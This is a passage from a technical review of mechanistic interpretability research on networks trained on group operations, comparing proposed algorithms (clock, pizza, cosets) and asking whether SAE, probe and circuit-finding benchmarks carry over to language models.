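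The hidden layer offers even better test cases, because the theorems show which features are absent without inspecting the weights. If each neuron has the same frequency for both inputs and squares their sum, its activation contains no wave in a + mb for any m from 2 to 111, which gives 6,160 absent waves modulo 113. These are more demanding controls than random labels. For example, a + 2b is a simple function of the inputs that takes every value equally often, like the correct answer a + b, and knowing a + b gives no information about it.

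On the complete table, a linear probe should explain none of the variance in these waves. A probe with its own hidden layer could succeed, because it could identify a and b from the activations and then calculate a + 2b itself. The rate of such false positives would show how much of the arithmetic a flexible probe can do without the network.

The prediction is less exact for other architectures. A ReLU neuron also produces weaker waves at higher multiples of its frequency, and some of these depend on a + 2b, so the researcher would have to calculate the expected level from the weights. In a transformer trained on modular addition, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) found that most neurons were close to degree-2 polynomials of sines and cosines at a single frequency. These polynomials contain no wave in a + 2b, so a probe should find very little there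 too.

Linear probes can also miss features that are present. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of network on the same text and examined their embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999. The embeddings from an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, had more Fourier power at period 10 than those from a transformer. Yet linear probes did no better than chance at reading a number's last digit from the LSTM's embeddings, while on the transformer's they scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The LSTM's embeddings of numbers with the same last digit varied so much in other ways that the groups for different digits overlapped.

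## If the features are known, is the algorithm known too?

Circuit analysis aims to explain both which features a network has and how it combines them into an answer, whereas an SAE or a probe addresses only the features. Knowing the features doesn't necessarily settle the algorithm. Several teams have studied nearly identical group networks and agree about the irreps, but they have published different algorithms.

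### A Fourier algorithm for addition

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* gives the first detailed account of the algorithm. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the addition table modulo 113 and concluded that it adds in three steps. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113.

1. The embedding turns the inputs into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
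2. The attention heads and neurons combine these into waves in the sum: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).
3. The output weights give each candidate c the score cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a + b − c)).

The network does this at several frequencies and adds up the scores. Its embedding had noticeable strength at six frequencies, but only five (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) mattered later in the network. The weights from neurons to scores came almost entirely from ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along those directions, waves in a + b explained 93 to 98 percent of the variance in the neurons' activations.

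The researchers then removed parts of the network's computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70 percent. Keeping only the ten directions in the neurons' activations halved the loss, and removing those directions raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving every answer the same probability. When the researchers replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple polynomials in the waves of one frequency, the loss rose by only 3 percent.

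These tests are strong evidence for the first and third steps, and weaker evidence about how the second step works. The second step turns waves in a and b into waves in a + b, but a ReLU neuron cannot directly multiply two numbers. Most of the later disagreements concern this step.

### Matrices or cosets

Chughtai and colleagues extended the algorithm to any finite group by replacing waves with the matrices of an irrep ρ. In their account, the network stores ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each candidate c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹). This trace is largest when c = ab, because the product is then the identity matrix. For modular addition, the trace equals 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Fourier algorithm is a special case.

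Their four lines of evidence came from a network with 128 neurons, trained on the permutations of five objects. The first was that the scores resembled the traces of two irreps, the sign irrep and the standard irrep. The standard irrep has dimension 4 and is what remains of the 5 × 5 permutation matrices after removing the trivial irrep. Together the two traces explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the scores, and removing the rest did not change the loss.

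Next, they examined the weights and found that the embeddings used only 17 of a possible 120 dimensions, one for the sign and 16 for the standard irrep. Third, they found that 7 neurons represented the sign, 119 represented the standard irrep and 2 were always off. By changing coordinates, they recovered the matrices ρ(ab) from the activations almost exactly. Finally, removing the ρ(ab) component of the activations in the standard irrep raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, while removing the ρ(a) and ρ(b) components had no effect.

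Chughtai and colleagues also asked whether different runs learn the same circuits. They trained two architectures on seven groups, with four runs of each, and made 50 runs on the permutations of five objects. The verdict was mixed. All the networks fitted the matrix account, which supports what they call weak universality. But the irreps, their number and the order in which they appeared varied between runs, which counts against strong universality, the claim that similar training always produces the same features and circuits. Among the 50 runs, the most common outcome was two irreps, usually the sign and the standard irrep, and no run learned the irrep of dimension 6. (The maximum-margin theorem, under which every irrep appears, requires a much wider network with squared activations.)

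Networks learned the standard irrep much more often than the irrep obtained by multiplying it by the sign. This was puzzling, because the two have the same dimension and the second performs better for a given size of weights.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) recreated this setup for the permutations of five and six objects and concluded that the networks use cosets instead. Because the order of multiplication matters in these groups, a subgroup has two kinds of coset. For the subgroup that leaves the object in place 1 where it is, one kind groups permutations by where they send that object, and the other groups them by which object they put in place 1.

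A neuron can use both kinds at once. In one of their examples, the neuron in effect tests whether the product moves the object in place 5 to place 1. The right input acts first and moves that object to some place m. The left input then brings whatever is in some place n to place 1. The object from place 5 therefore ends up in place 1 only if m and n are the same. The neuron adds one weight for n and one for m:

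| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for n, from the left input | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Weight for m, from the right input | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The sum is zero exactly when m = n. If the neuron fires, the product doesn't move the object from place 5 to place 1. If it doesn't fire, the sum is either zero or negative, and a second neuron with all the signs reversed can distinguish the two cases. There are 25 such tests, one for each pair of places, and their results identify any of the 120 permutations.

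Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on five objects and 100 on six. Over 99.2 percent of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most were almost constant on cosets. Removing the neurons that failed this test did not change the accuracy of 126 of the 128 networks.

Much of the earlier evidence fits both a network that multiplies matrices and one that counts cosets. The trace of a permutation matrix is the number of objects that stay in place, and splitting off the trivial irrep subtracts 1. In the standard irrep, the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹) is therefore one less than the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place. Each of these objects corresponds to a coset that contains both ab and c, so counting shared cosets would give the same scores as multiplying matrices, apart from a constant. Recovering ρ(ab) from the activations doesn't settle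 the question either, because the entries of ρ(ab) are weighted sums of the indicators of these cosets.

Other evidence did distinguish between the accounts. Stander and colleagues found no sign that the networks multiply matrices, except for the sign irrep, where the matrices are +1 and −1. The output weights of neurons with the same coset had an average correlation of 81.4 percent, while those of neurons with merely equivalent subgroups had almost none, even though such neurons often share an irrep. The researchers also swapped ReLU for the absolute value, which allows one neuron to replace a sign-reversed pair. The average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, an improvement there was no reason to expect under the matrix account.

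### How the neurons work together

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, returned to the same task and architecture. They argue that both earlier accounts describe individual neurons correctly but leave out how the neurons work together. In their networks, the weights of each neuron lie in one irrep and are also constant on cosets. Together, these properties require a finite set of vectors that the irrep's matrices only rearrange. In the standard irrep, the smallest such set has five vectors, one for each object.

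In the notation of He and colleagues' theorem, where three vectors **p**, **q** and **r** describe a neuron, the weights for inputs a and b and candidate c are, up to scale,

**q**ᵀρ(a)**p**, −**p**ᵀρ(b)**r** and −**q**ᵀρ(c)**r**.

The vectors **q** and **r** both come from the finite set. The network has at least one neuron for every pair (**q**, **r**), and **p** is the same for all neurons.

For the standard irrep, this scheme has 25 neurons, and **p** amounts to five numbers, one for each place. The neuron in Stander and colleagues' example fits the scheme, with the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. Each neuron tests whether the product moves the object in one place to another, and takes points away from the candidates that do so. Any candidate can therefore lose points to five neurons, one for each object.

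If the candidate is the right answer, the weights cancel in all five neurons and the candidate loses no points. If it is wrong, some of the five sums are not zero. They still add up to zero, because each number appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so at least one sum must be positive. That neuron fires and the candidate loses points. With the numbers above, the highest-scoring wrong answer loses 2 points on each of the 14,400 input pairs.

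This scheme works without pairs of neurons with reversed signs. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value would double the points each wrong answer loses, which could explain the drop in loss without treating the neurons as switches for cosets. The scheme also scores wrong answers differently from the matrix account, where traces give the same score to all ten answers one swap away from the right one. Here those answers lose between 2 and 8 points.

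The size of the finite set may also explain the puzzle about the standard irrep. The smallest set for the standard irrep has 5 vectors, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons. The standard irrep multiplied by the sign needs at least 10 vectors, and therefore at least 100 neurons. Wu and colleagues found that ranking the irreps by the size of their smallest set matches the ranking by how often the networks of Chughtai and colleagues learned them, while ranking them by dimension does not.

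The theorem by He and colleagues leaves **p**, **q** and **r** free, but the algorithm depends on how these vectors vary from neuron to neuron. If **p** varied, the argument about the five sums could fail even though every neuron still matched the theorem's description.

### Proofs that depend on the explanation

Wu and colleagues tested their account with compact proofs, a method from earlier work by Gross and colleagues. A program takes a network's weights and an explanation of them, and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound has to be valid even if the explanation is wrong, so a bad explanation can make it useless but never too high. A record of the program's run can be turned into a formal proof.

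The simplest program ignores the explanation and tries every input, which gives the exact accuracy. With m neurons and a group of size |G|, this takes time proportional to m|G|³. A good explanation makes a shortcut possible:

1. The program builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It works out by how much the right answer leads in the idealized network. The symmetry of the explanation makes this lead the same for every input pair, so one calculation is enough.
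3. It calculates a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones.
4. It counts the input pairs for which this limit is smaller than the lead. On those pairs, the real network must give the right answer.

The shortcut takes time proportional to m|G|². For the permutations of five objects it took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input.

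The 100 networks trained on this group had an average accuracy of 100 percent when tested on every input. The program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 of them and guaranteed nothing for roughly half. The average bound was 50.4 percent. A similar program based on the coset account guaranteed nothing for any of the networks.

Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks with poor bounds departed from their account in one of two ways. In some, **p** varied from neuron to neuron. These networks had a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a poor solution. In others, neurons were missing for some pairs of vectors, and the researchers suspect that these networks approximate the full sum. Among the 55 networks with neither problem, the average bound was 91.7 percent.

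All 100 networks had neurons with a single irrep each that were also constant on cosets. A researcher who checked only for those properties would have passed every network, and would not have noticed that about half of them work in a way nobody could explain.

A compact proof can fail even when the explanation behind it is correct, because a researcher has to translate the explanation into a program by hand and may make the translation unnecessarily pessimistic. Wu and colleagues accept that they may have done this to the coset account, so its failure is only weak evidence against it. Passing Stander and colleagues' interventions is also weak evidence for the account, because when Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which it could not be true, the results were in the same direction as before.

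### Clocks and pizzas

Researchers have also found more than one algorithm for modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which doesn't depend on the inputs. Both represented the numbers as points on circles. The transformer with ordinary attention used the algorithm Nanda and colleagues had described, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock because it adds angles. The one with constant attention used a different algorithm, which they call the pizza.

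The pizza begins by averaging the two points on the circle:

½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The average lies inside the circle, on a line through the center whose direction depends only on a + b. The neurons then double its angle, and the output weights compare the result with each candidate c. For one frequency, the clock gives c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), while the pizza gives it |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

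Because of the extra factor, the pizza does badly when the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, since their average is then close to the center. For example, three pairs that add up to 1 modulo 7 give the right answer these scores:

| Sum | Pizza, frequency 1 | Pizza, frequency 2 | Pizza, frequency 3 | Pizza, total | Clock, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
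| 3 + 5 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 1.75 | 3.00 |
| 2 + 6 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 1.75 | 3.00 |

A pair of inputs that gives a weak signal at one frequency gives a stronger one at another, so using several frequencies makes the pizza algorithm more reliable. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the embedding of the network with constant attention, its accuracy was 32.8 percent. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4 percent, and the network with ordinary attention reached 100 percent.

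The formulas can also be compared directly. When circles were tested one at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in the scores of the network with constant attention, and the clock formula explained about 75 percent. Another test measured whether a small change to either input's embedding affects a score in the same way, as it should in the pizza algorithm. The average similarity was 99 percent in that network and 33 percent in the one with ordinary attention. Other networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and some used algorithms without circles.

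An SAE or a probe that found the right frequencies in the embedding would be graded the same whether the network used the clock algorithm or the pizza algorithm. The difference can arise even under the theorems' assumptions. In the very wide networks that He and colleagues analyze, where both inputs share one list of weights, the score at each frequency is proportional to cos²(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b − c)), which depends on a − b, as in the pizza algorithm. With separate lists and independent phases, the score does not depend on a − b, as in the clock algorithm.

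The pizza account also did not explain how the neurons double the angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues checked this step by running every possible input through the neurons, which confirms only that the angle doubles. Wu and colleagues describe an explanation by Yip and colleagues (2024). Each neuron has its own phase and applies ReLU to a sum of two waves. Adding up the outputs of many neurons with different phases approximates an integral that equals the pizza's score, up to a constant.

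### One abstract algorithm

McCracken and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clocks and pizzas are versions of one algorithm. They model it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a calculation into smaller ones. For example, a number modulo 91 is determined by its remainders modulo 7 and modulo 13. If those are 3 and 10, the number must be 10, because each remainder narrows the answer to a coset and only 10 lies in both.

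A prime modulus can't be split in this way, so the researchers define approximate cosets. At frequency 2 modulo 7, the numbers go around the circle in the order 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. A run of neighbors, such as 4, 1 and 5, is an approximate coset. They prove that a first-layer ReLU neuron with a single frequency is active on an approximate coset that contains the right answer. Each frequency narrows down the answer, and several together identify it.

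They also calculate how many frequencies are enough. Suppose that a network adds up m cosine scores with random frequencies modulo n, so that the right answer scores m. With probability at least P, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2P)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 113, P = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, six frequencies are enough. Rangamani's network also used six, and Nanda and colleagues found five in theirs. This result helps explain why such networks can work without the other 50 or so frequencies, even though the largest margin requires all of them. In clocks, pizzas and simpler networks, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

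The proofs assume that each neuron has a single frequency, so they show how much of the algorithm follows from the features alone. The general strategy of narrowing down the answer one frequency at a time does follow, but the factor that depends on a − b doesn't, so the abstract algorithm can't be used to predict which sums a one-circle network will get wrong. Whether clocks and pizzas count as the same algorithm therefore depends on what a researcher wants to predict.

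### What the features leave open

This ambiguity also arises outside group tasks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks that compute simple true-or-false functions and are small enough that every candidate explanation can be listed. In every case, more than one explanation of the network's behavior met the standards used in circuit analysis. Several circuits could reproduce the same behavior, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also match the same network in causal tests, and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

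Knowing the irreps rules out some of these candidates. For example, if every neuron has a single irrep, the network isn't using separate neurons to store separate entries of the multiplication table. But knowing the irreps wasn't enough to distinguish the matrix algorithm from the coset algorithm, or the clock from the pizza. Researchers also had to look at the scores for every input pair, compare weights across neurons and find out where a proof failed. The teams had measured the irreps, but deriving the same irreps from a theorem would not have settled the disagreement either. Researchers can therefore use derived features to test claims about features directly, but only to rule out some claims about algorithms.

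Researchers can also test whether two networks use the same algorithm without identifying the algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, make variants of each network by changing components that don't affect the behavior in question. They then measure how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's. If a network resembles the other network's variants as closely as it resembles its own, the method gives a score near 1, and they conclude that the two share an algorithm.

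They tested this on transformers hand-coded to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms were based on sorting and two on counting, with 100 variants of each. Different sorting algorithms averaged a score of 0.43 with each other, but only 0.01 with the counting algorithms. On sentences like the Mary-and-John example, models scored 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but 0.13 across the two. This agrees with earlier circuit analyses, which found one circuit in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models.

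Group networks would be a hard test for this method. Two clocks with different frequencies use the same algorithm, but waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over the complete table, so no linear map can turn one network's waves in a + b into the other's. For a clock and a pizza with the same frequencies, a linear map from the clock's waves would explain about 81 percent of the variance in the pizza's. The method might therefore give a low similarity score to the two clocks and a high one to the clock and the pizza, because the score would depend on the features instead of the algorithm.

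## Does success on a group-trained network carry over to a language model?

Most interpretability researchers want methods that work on language models, where they can't check the answers. A group-trained network is one of four substitutes on which they can check at least some of the answers.

| Substitute | What researchers know | Where the features come from |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic activations | The direction of every feature, and when it is active | The experimenter draws them at random |
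| Network with a built-in circuit | Which components do which step of the task | A compiler writes the weights, or special training makes the network follow a program |
| Language model with a supervised dictionary | A direction for each value of an attribute that a person chose | Ordinary training on text |
| Group-trained network | Which irreps can appear, and how a neuron's weights fit together | Ordinary training on a multiplication table |

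In the first three rows, researchers know less about the more natural networks. Group-trained networks partly avoid this trade-off, but people would train them only to study them.

### Synthetic activations

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added about 20 of them together to make each activation. They gave their SAEs 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, which matched the data. In the more realistic of their two settings, the most common features appeared on about 6 percent of inputs and the rarest on about three in a million. All four SAE designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features.

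Those were almost all common features, which makes the result less bad than it sounds. The most common 9 percent of features account for about 59 percent of all feature occurrences, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the data with them alone. But differences in frequency can't explain the poor recovery in the simpler setting, where every feature was equally common. There, one of the three designs explained about 67 percent of the variance, yet only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

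The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9 percent of the features in the simpler setting and 43 percent in the realistic one. Its measured performance therefore depended heavily on what the experimenter assumed about how often features occur.

*SynthSAEBench* uses more realistic assumptions. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features can only appear with a more general one, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and some exclude each other. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features. When the researchers used each latent to detect its closest feature, the best SAE design had an average F1 score of about 0.88. Probes trained on the correct labels scored 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations did contain the information needed to detect those features.

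The benchmark also revealed a problem with Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. They reconstructed the activations better than any other design but recovered the features poorly. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, reconstruction improved further while recovery got worse. Researchers could not have seen this in a language model, where they can measure reconstruction but not recovery.

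The weakness of synthetic data is that its designers have to choose the number of features, the strength of their correlations and many other properties without knowing the right values for a language model. *SynthSAEBench* also warns of "unknown unknowns", properties of real networks that nobody has thought to include.

### Built-in circuits

Compiled models at least compute something. *Tracr* (2023) compares interpretability research without them to designing a microscope lens with no familiar object to look at. But it acknowledges that anyone is unlikely to compile a full language model. Compiled weights are also very different from trained ones. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most compiled weights are zero and that the features never share dimensions.

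Gupta and colleagues therefore trained transformers to follow the compiled programs. Their method has three parts:

1. They assign each step of the program to a component of the new network, such as an attention head.
2. During training, they copy a component's activation from one input to another. The network has to give the output that the program would give after the same swap.
3. They also swap the activations of components that have no assigned step, and penalize the network if its output changes.

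Without the third part, the unassigned components affected the output. The full method produced 86 networks, of which 85 follow compiled programs and one follows a simplified version of the circuit for the Mary-and-John sentences.

Gupta and colleagues compared automatic circuit-finding methods on 16 of these networks. ACDC, which intervenes on one connection at a time, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which uses gradients to learn which parts to keep. Earlier comparisons had found little difference between the two. But Gupta and colleagues also noticed that the networks had very small gradients, possibly because the networks had been trained until they followed the program perfectly. The gradient-based methods may therefore have lost because of how the researchers built the benchmark.

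In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ten InterpBench networks to test faithfulness, the score that circuit researchers rely on. Faithfulness measures how closely the output matches the full network's when signals from outside the circuit are replaced. They compared circuits of equal size and checked whether higher-scoring circuits agreed more often with the full network on new prompts.

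On one task, Geng and colleagues compared the built-in circuit with altered versions of it, replacing signals from outside each circuit with zeros. The score favored the worse circuit in 72 percent of these comparisons, and on average that circuit agreed with the network 61 percentage points less often than the better one. This was partly because the zeros gave the remaining components inputs they would not normally receive. When the researchers restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, the score favored the better circuit in 96 of them.

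One weakness of the study is that it measures agreement with the full network while replacing signals from outside the circuit with activations from other prompts, so the circuit that scores better isn't necessarily the true mechanism. Still, the built-in circuits agreed with their networks on at least 97 percent of answers, while a published circuit for completing Python documentation, which people had found in a pretrained model, agreed on 34 percent. That is a good reason to prefer built-in circuits to published ones as a standard.

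### Supervised dictionaries

Makelov and colleagues worked with a real language model, GPT-2 Small, but only on the Mary-and-John sentences. To get the direction for a name, they averaged the activations over all prompts with that name in a given role and subtracted the overall average. They then changed the name by subtracting its direction and adding another name's, and the model gave the intended answer more than 80 percent of the time.

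SAEs trained on web text did much worse. Researchers often had to change 32 or more of their latents to have a clear effect. They did about as well as SAEs trained on the task whose directions were fixed at random.

Makelov and colleagues also found a cause of some failures, which they call occlusion. At one attention head, the activations encoded both the correct answer and the repeated name, and both affected the output about equally. The directions for the correct names were slightly longer, and SAEs found many latents for them but few for the repeated names. When the researchers shortened the longer directions, SAEs found more latents for the repeated names. SAEs might have the same problem with a group network whose frequencies differ in strength.

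Venhoff and colleagues applied the approach to a second task, in which the model continues a repeated pattern, and to larger models. In Gemma-2-2B, edits with the supervised dictionary succeeded more than 80 percent of the time. Edits limited to two SAE latents succeeded 25 percent of the time with an SAE of about 65,000 latents and 5 percent with one of about 16,000.

These results come from a network that people trained for its own sake, which is a major advantage. But a low score is ambiguous, because a person chose the attributes.

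### How group networks differ from language models

Group networks are unlike language models in at least five ways:

| | Network for addition modulo 113 | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Exact: adding 1 to either input always adds 1 to the answer | At best approximate, and only for some words |
| Inputs | 12,769 pairs, which a researcher can check one by one | Practically unlimited |
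| Active features | Every learned frequency, on every input | Probably a small fraction on any input |
| Superposition (more features than dimensions) | Little or none, since all 56 frequencies fit in 112 dimensions | Probably a lot |
| Task | One, which the researcher knows exactly | Many, most of which nobody has described |

Some of these differences make the test easier, because the researcher knows which features to look for and can check a claim on every input. Others remove a difficulty that a method was designed to handle. For example, SAEs are meant to untangle superposition. Korznikov and colleagues gave them 32 features per dimension, but an embedding with six frequencies has only half a feature for each dimension it uses.

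In one respect, a group network is a harder test for an SAE than a language model is. Its features are always active, which can lead the SAE to use one latent per number.

### Waves in language models

The two kinds of network do share some features. Zhou and colleagues reported in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) that language models represent numbers with waves. According to the summary in *Close enough?* (2026), slow waves give the approximate size of the answer, while attention layers use fast waves for modular arithmetic. Most of this evidence came from a GPT-2-XL model that the researchers had trained further on addition.

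Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B add numbers from 0 to 99, without training the models further. They found that a number's activation combines a straight line with circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100, a shape they call a helix. The number's position on the circle of period 10, for example, gives its last digit.

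One test of whether GPT-J uses the helix gave the model a problem with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activation with the helix's approximation of the activation for the right number. This raised the right answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 6.13 for an approximation using the same number of principal components. A helix fitted to numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect.

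The helix is an incomplete description even for numbers, since principal components did better on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation. Researchers also disagree about which algorithm the models use. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that all three models use the clock, because the last token's activation contains a helix for a + b. But the pizza algorithm also produces waves in a + b, and Nikankin and colleagues claim that these models rely on a collection of rules of thumb in individual neurons.

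The group theorems don't predict the helix in a language model, so it isn't a derived feature. Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around at 100. Even if it did, the helix's four periods would correspond to frequencies 50, 20, 10 and 1 out of 50 possible ones, and the theorems would give no reason to expect those four. Those periods probably have more to do with writing numbers in base ten.

The waves in a language model may also have a different cause from those in a group network, where the task produces them. Fu and colleagues found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in both transformers and classical word embeddings, which are tables of word statistics that don't do any arithmetic. The peaks remained when the researchers altered the training text in ways that made probes for modular structure less accurate. The statistics of written numbers may therefore be enough to produce the waves in a language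 model.

Nor does a cyclic task guarantee the matching group algorithm, as Feucht and colleagues found with Llama-3.1-8B and the months.

These findings make group networks more relevant, but only to a small part of a language model. In both kinds of network, several circles are active together whenever a number appears. A method that can't separate the circles in a group network might well fail to separate them in GPT-J, where it would also have to distinguish them from everything else the model represents.

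### What a pass and a fail are worth

Suppose a researcher thinks a method has an even chance of being reliable on language models, and then tests it on a group network. How far the result should change that estimate depends on how often reliable and unreliable methods would pass. These figures are invented to show the pattern:

| Type of test | Reliable methods that pass | Unreliable methods that pass | Chance of being reliable after a pass | Chance of being reliable after a fail |
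|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, and within the method's scope | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Outside the method's scope | 30% | 20% | 60% | 47% |
| The developers tuned the method on it | 98% | 95% | 51% | 29% |

Passing an easy test is weak evidence that a method is reliable, because many unreliable methods would also pass. It shows that the method can find group-theoretic features in a group-trained network. To extend this result to language models, a researcher has to argue that the differences between the networks don't affect how well the method works. Failing the same test is much stronger evidence against the method, unless the features are outside its scope.

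When a method fails on a group-trained network, its supporters can reasonably say it was never meant to find such features, provided they stated that limit before the test. But if SAEs aren't meant for circles that are always active together, GPT-J's representation of numbers seems to be outside their scope too.

A probe's failure on a group-trained network is harder to excuse, because a probe doesn't assume that features are sparse. If it reports a frequency that the network lacks, the geometry of the circles can't explain the error. Failure is even harder to excuse in circuit analysis, because circuit analysts claim to explain whatever computation the network performs.

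If a method has been tuned to the test, passing is almost no evidence that it works on a language model. Tuning can happen by accident. If researchers try 20 useless variants of a method, and each has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. Deliberate tuning is also easy. A program that took the Fourier transform of every list of weights would score perfectly on modular addition but be useless on ordinary text.

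A method can benefit from the regularities of a benchmark, as work on compiled models shows. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to turn compiled weights back into programs. It reproduced more than 30 percent of the test programs exactly, and over 70 percent of its programs did the same thing as the originals. They attribute this success partly to the simple form of compiled weights, which ordinary training doesn't produce.

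A partial solution is to keep some groups secret from a method's developers. They could tune it on modular addition, and someone else could then test it on the symmetries of a polygon or on permutations. This would catch a method that works for only one group, but researchers need a different substitute, such as InterpBench or a supervised dictionary, to catch one that relies on the task having a group structure.

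### A lower bound, or the wrong difficulty?

Supporters of simple tests say a method must pass them before anyone should trust it on a language model. *SynthSAEBench* describes its benchmark as a "controlled lower-bound test", because the linear representation hypothesis holds exactly in the benchmark and SAEs still fall short. Gupta and colleagues make the same argument for testing circuit methods on InterpBench.

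The argument depends on a language model being harder in every way that matters to the method. This is plausible for *SynthSAEBench*, whose data has the structure SAEs were designed to find. It is doubtful for the gradient-based methods on InterpBench, and wrong for SAEs on group networks if features in language models are sparse. Small tasks can also cause a problem for probes that larger ones don't, because a linear probe that can fit any labels on 113 embeddings can't do so on millions of different activations.

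The argument is stronger for circuit analysis, given that researchers disagree about how small networks multiply permutations. But group tasks may be unusually ambiguous, because their symmetry lets different algorithms give the same scores. Many tasks in a language model may not have this property.

The best evidence on this question comes from Geng and colleagues, who ran the same four circuit-finding methods on InterpBench and on pretrained language models. These are the percentages of pairs for which faithfulness favored the worse circuit:

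| Outside signals replaced with | InterpBench | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from other prompts | 8.7 | 18.0 |
| Average activations | 12.0 | 27.6 |
| Zeros | 28.9 | 41.2 |

The problem appeared in both settings and was worse in the pretrained models, as expected from the lower-bound argument. But the ranking of the methods didn't carry over. With activations from other prompts, the circuits found by EAP-IG, a gradient-based method, had the lowest error rate of the four methods on InterpBench (2.5 percent) and the highest in the pretrained models (24.4 percent). Edge-SP, a version of subnetwork probing, went from the highest to the lowest. The rankings differed partly because nearly all of EAP-IG's circuits on InterpBench matched the network perfectly, which left few pairs to get wrong.

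*SynthSAEBench* provides some evidence that failures carry over. It reproduces several patterns seen in language models, such as SAEs that reconstruct well but have poor latents. Since the benchmark's designers already knew about these patterns, this is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

A failure on a group network is most useful when researchers can find its cause and then look for the same cause in a language model. For example, they could check whether an SAE has one latent per number by leaving some numbers out of its training data, and then run the same check on GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that numbers left out of the helix fit still fell in the right places on the helix. If an SAE couldn't reconstruct such numbers, the cause would probably be the SAE, not an irregularity in how GPT-J represents them.

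## Have any features of real language models been derived?

Researchers have derived features for word embeddings, which are much simpler than language models. Their theorems do not cover language models, but researchers have found features with similar shapes inside them. The best-studied example is the circle on which several models represent the months of the year.

### Circles for days and months

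Engels and colleagues found such circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by clustering SAE latents, as they had done for their two artificial circles. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle in separate clusters. In Mistral 7B, they found circles for days and months.

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use such circles by intervening on them in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models solved problems such as adding a number of months to a month. They concluded that the models compute with the circles. However, Feucht and colleagues found evidence that Llama-3.1-8B adds months in base ten, which makes it less clear what the circle of months is for.

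Engels and colleagues found these circles by searching for them. They had no theorem that predicted that months would form a circle, or how large the circle would be.

### From word counts to waves

Karkada and colleagues derive the circle from how often words occur near each other. Their theorems are about word embeddings, which give each word a single vector regardless of its context. Let P_i be the probability of word i, and P_ij the probability that words i and j occur close together. The derivation starts from a table with one row and one column per word:

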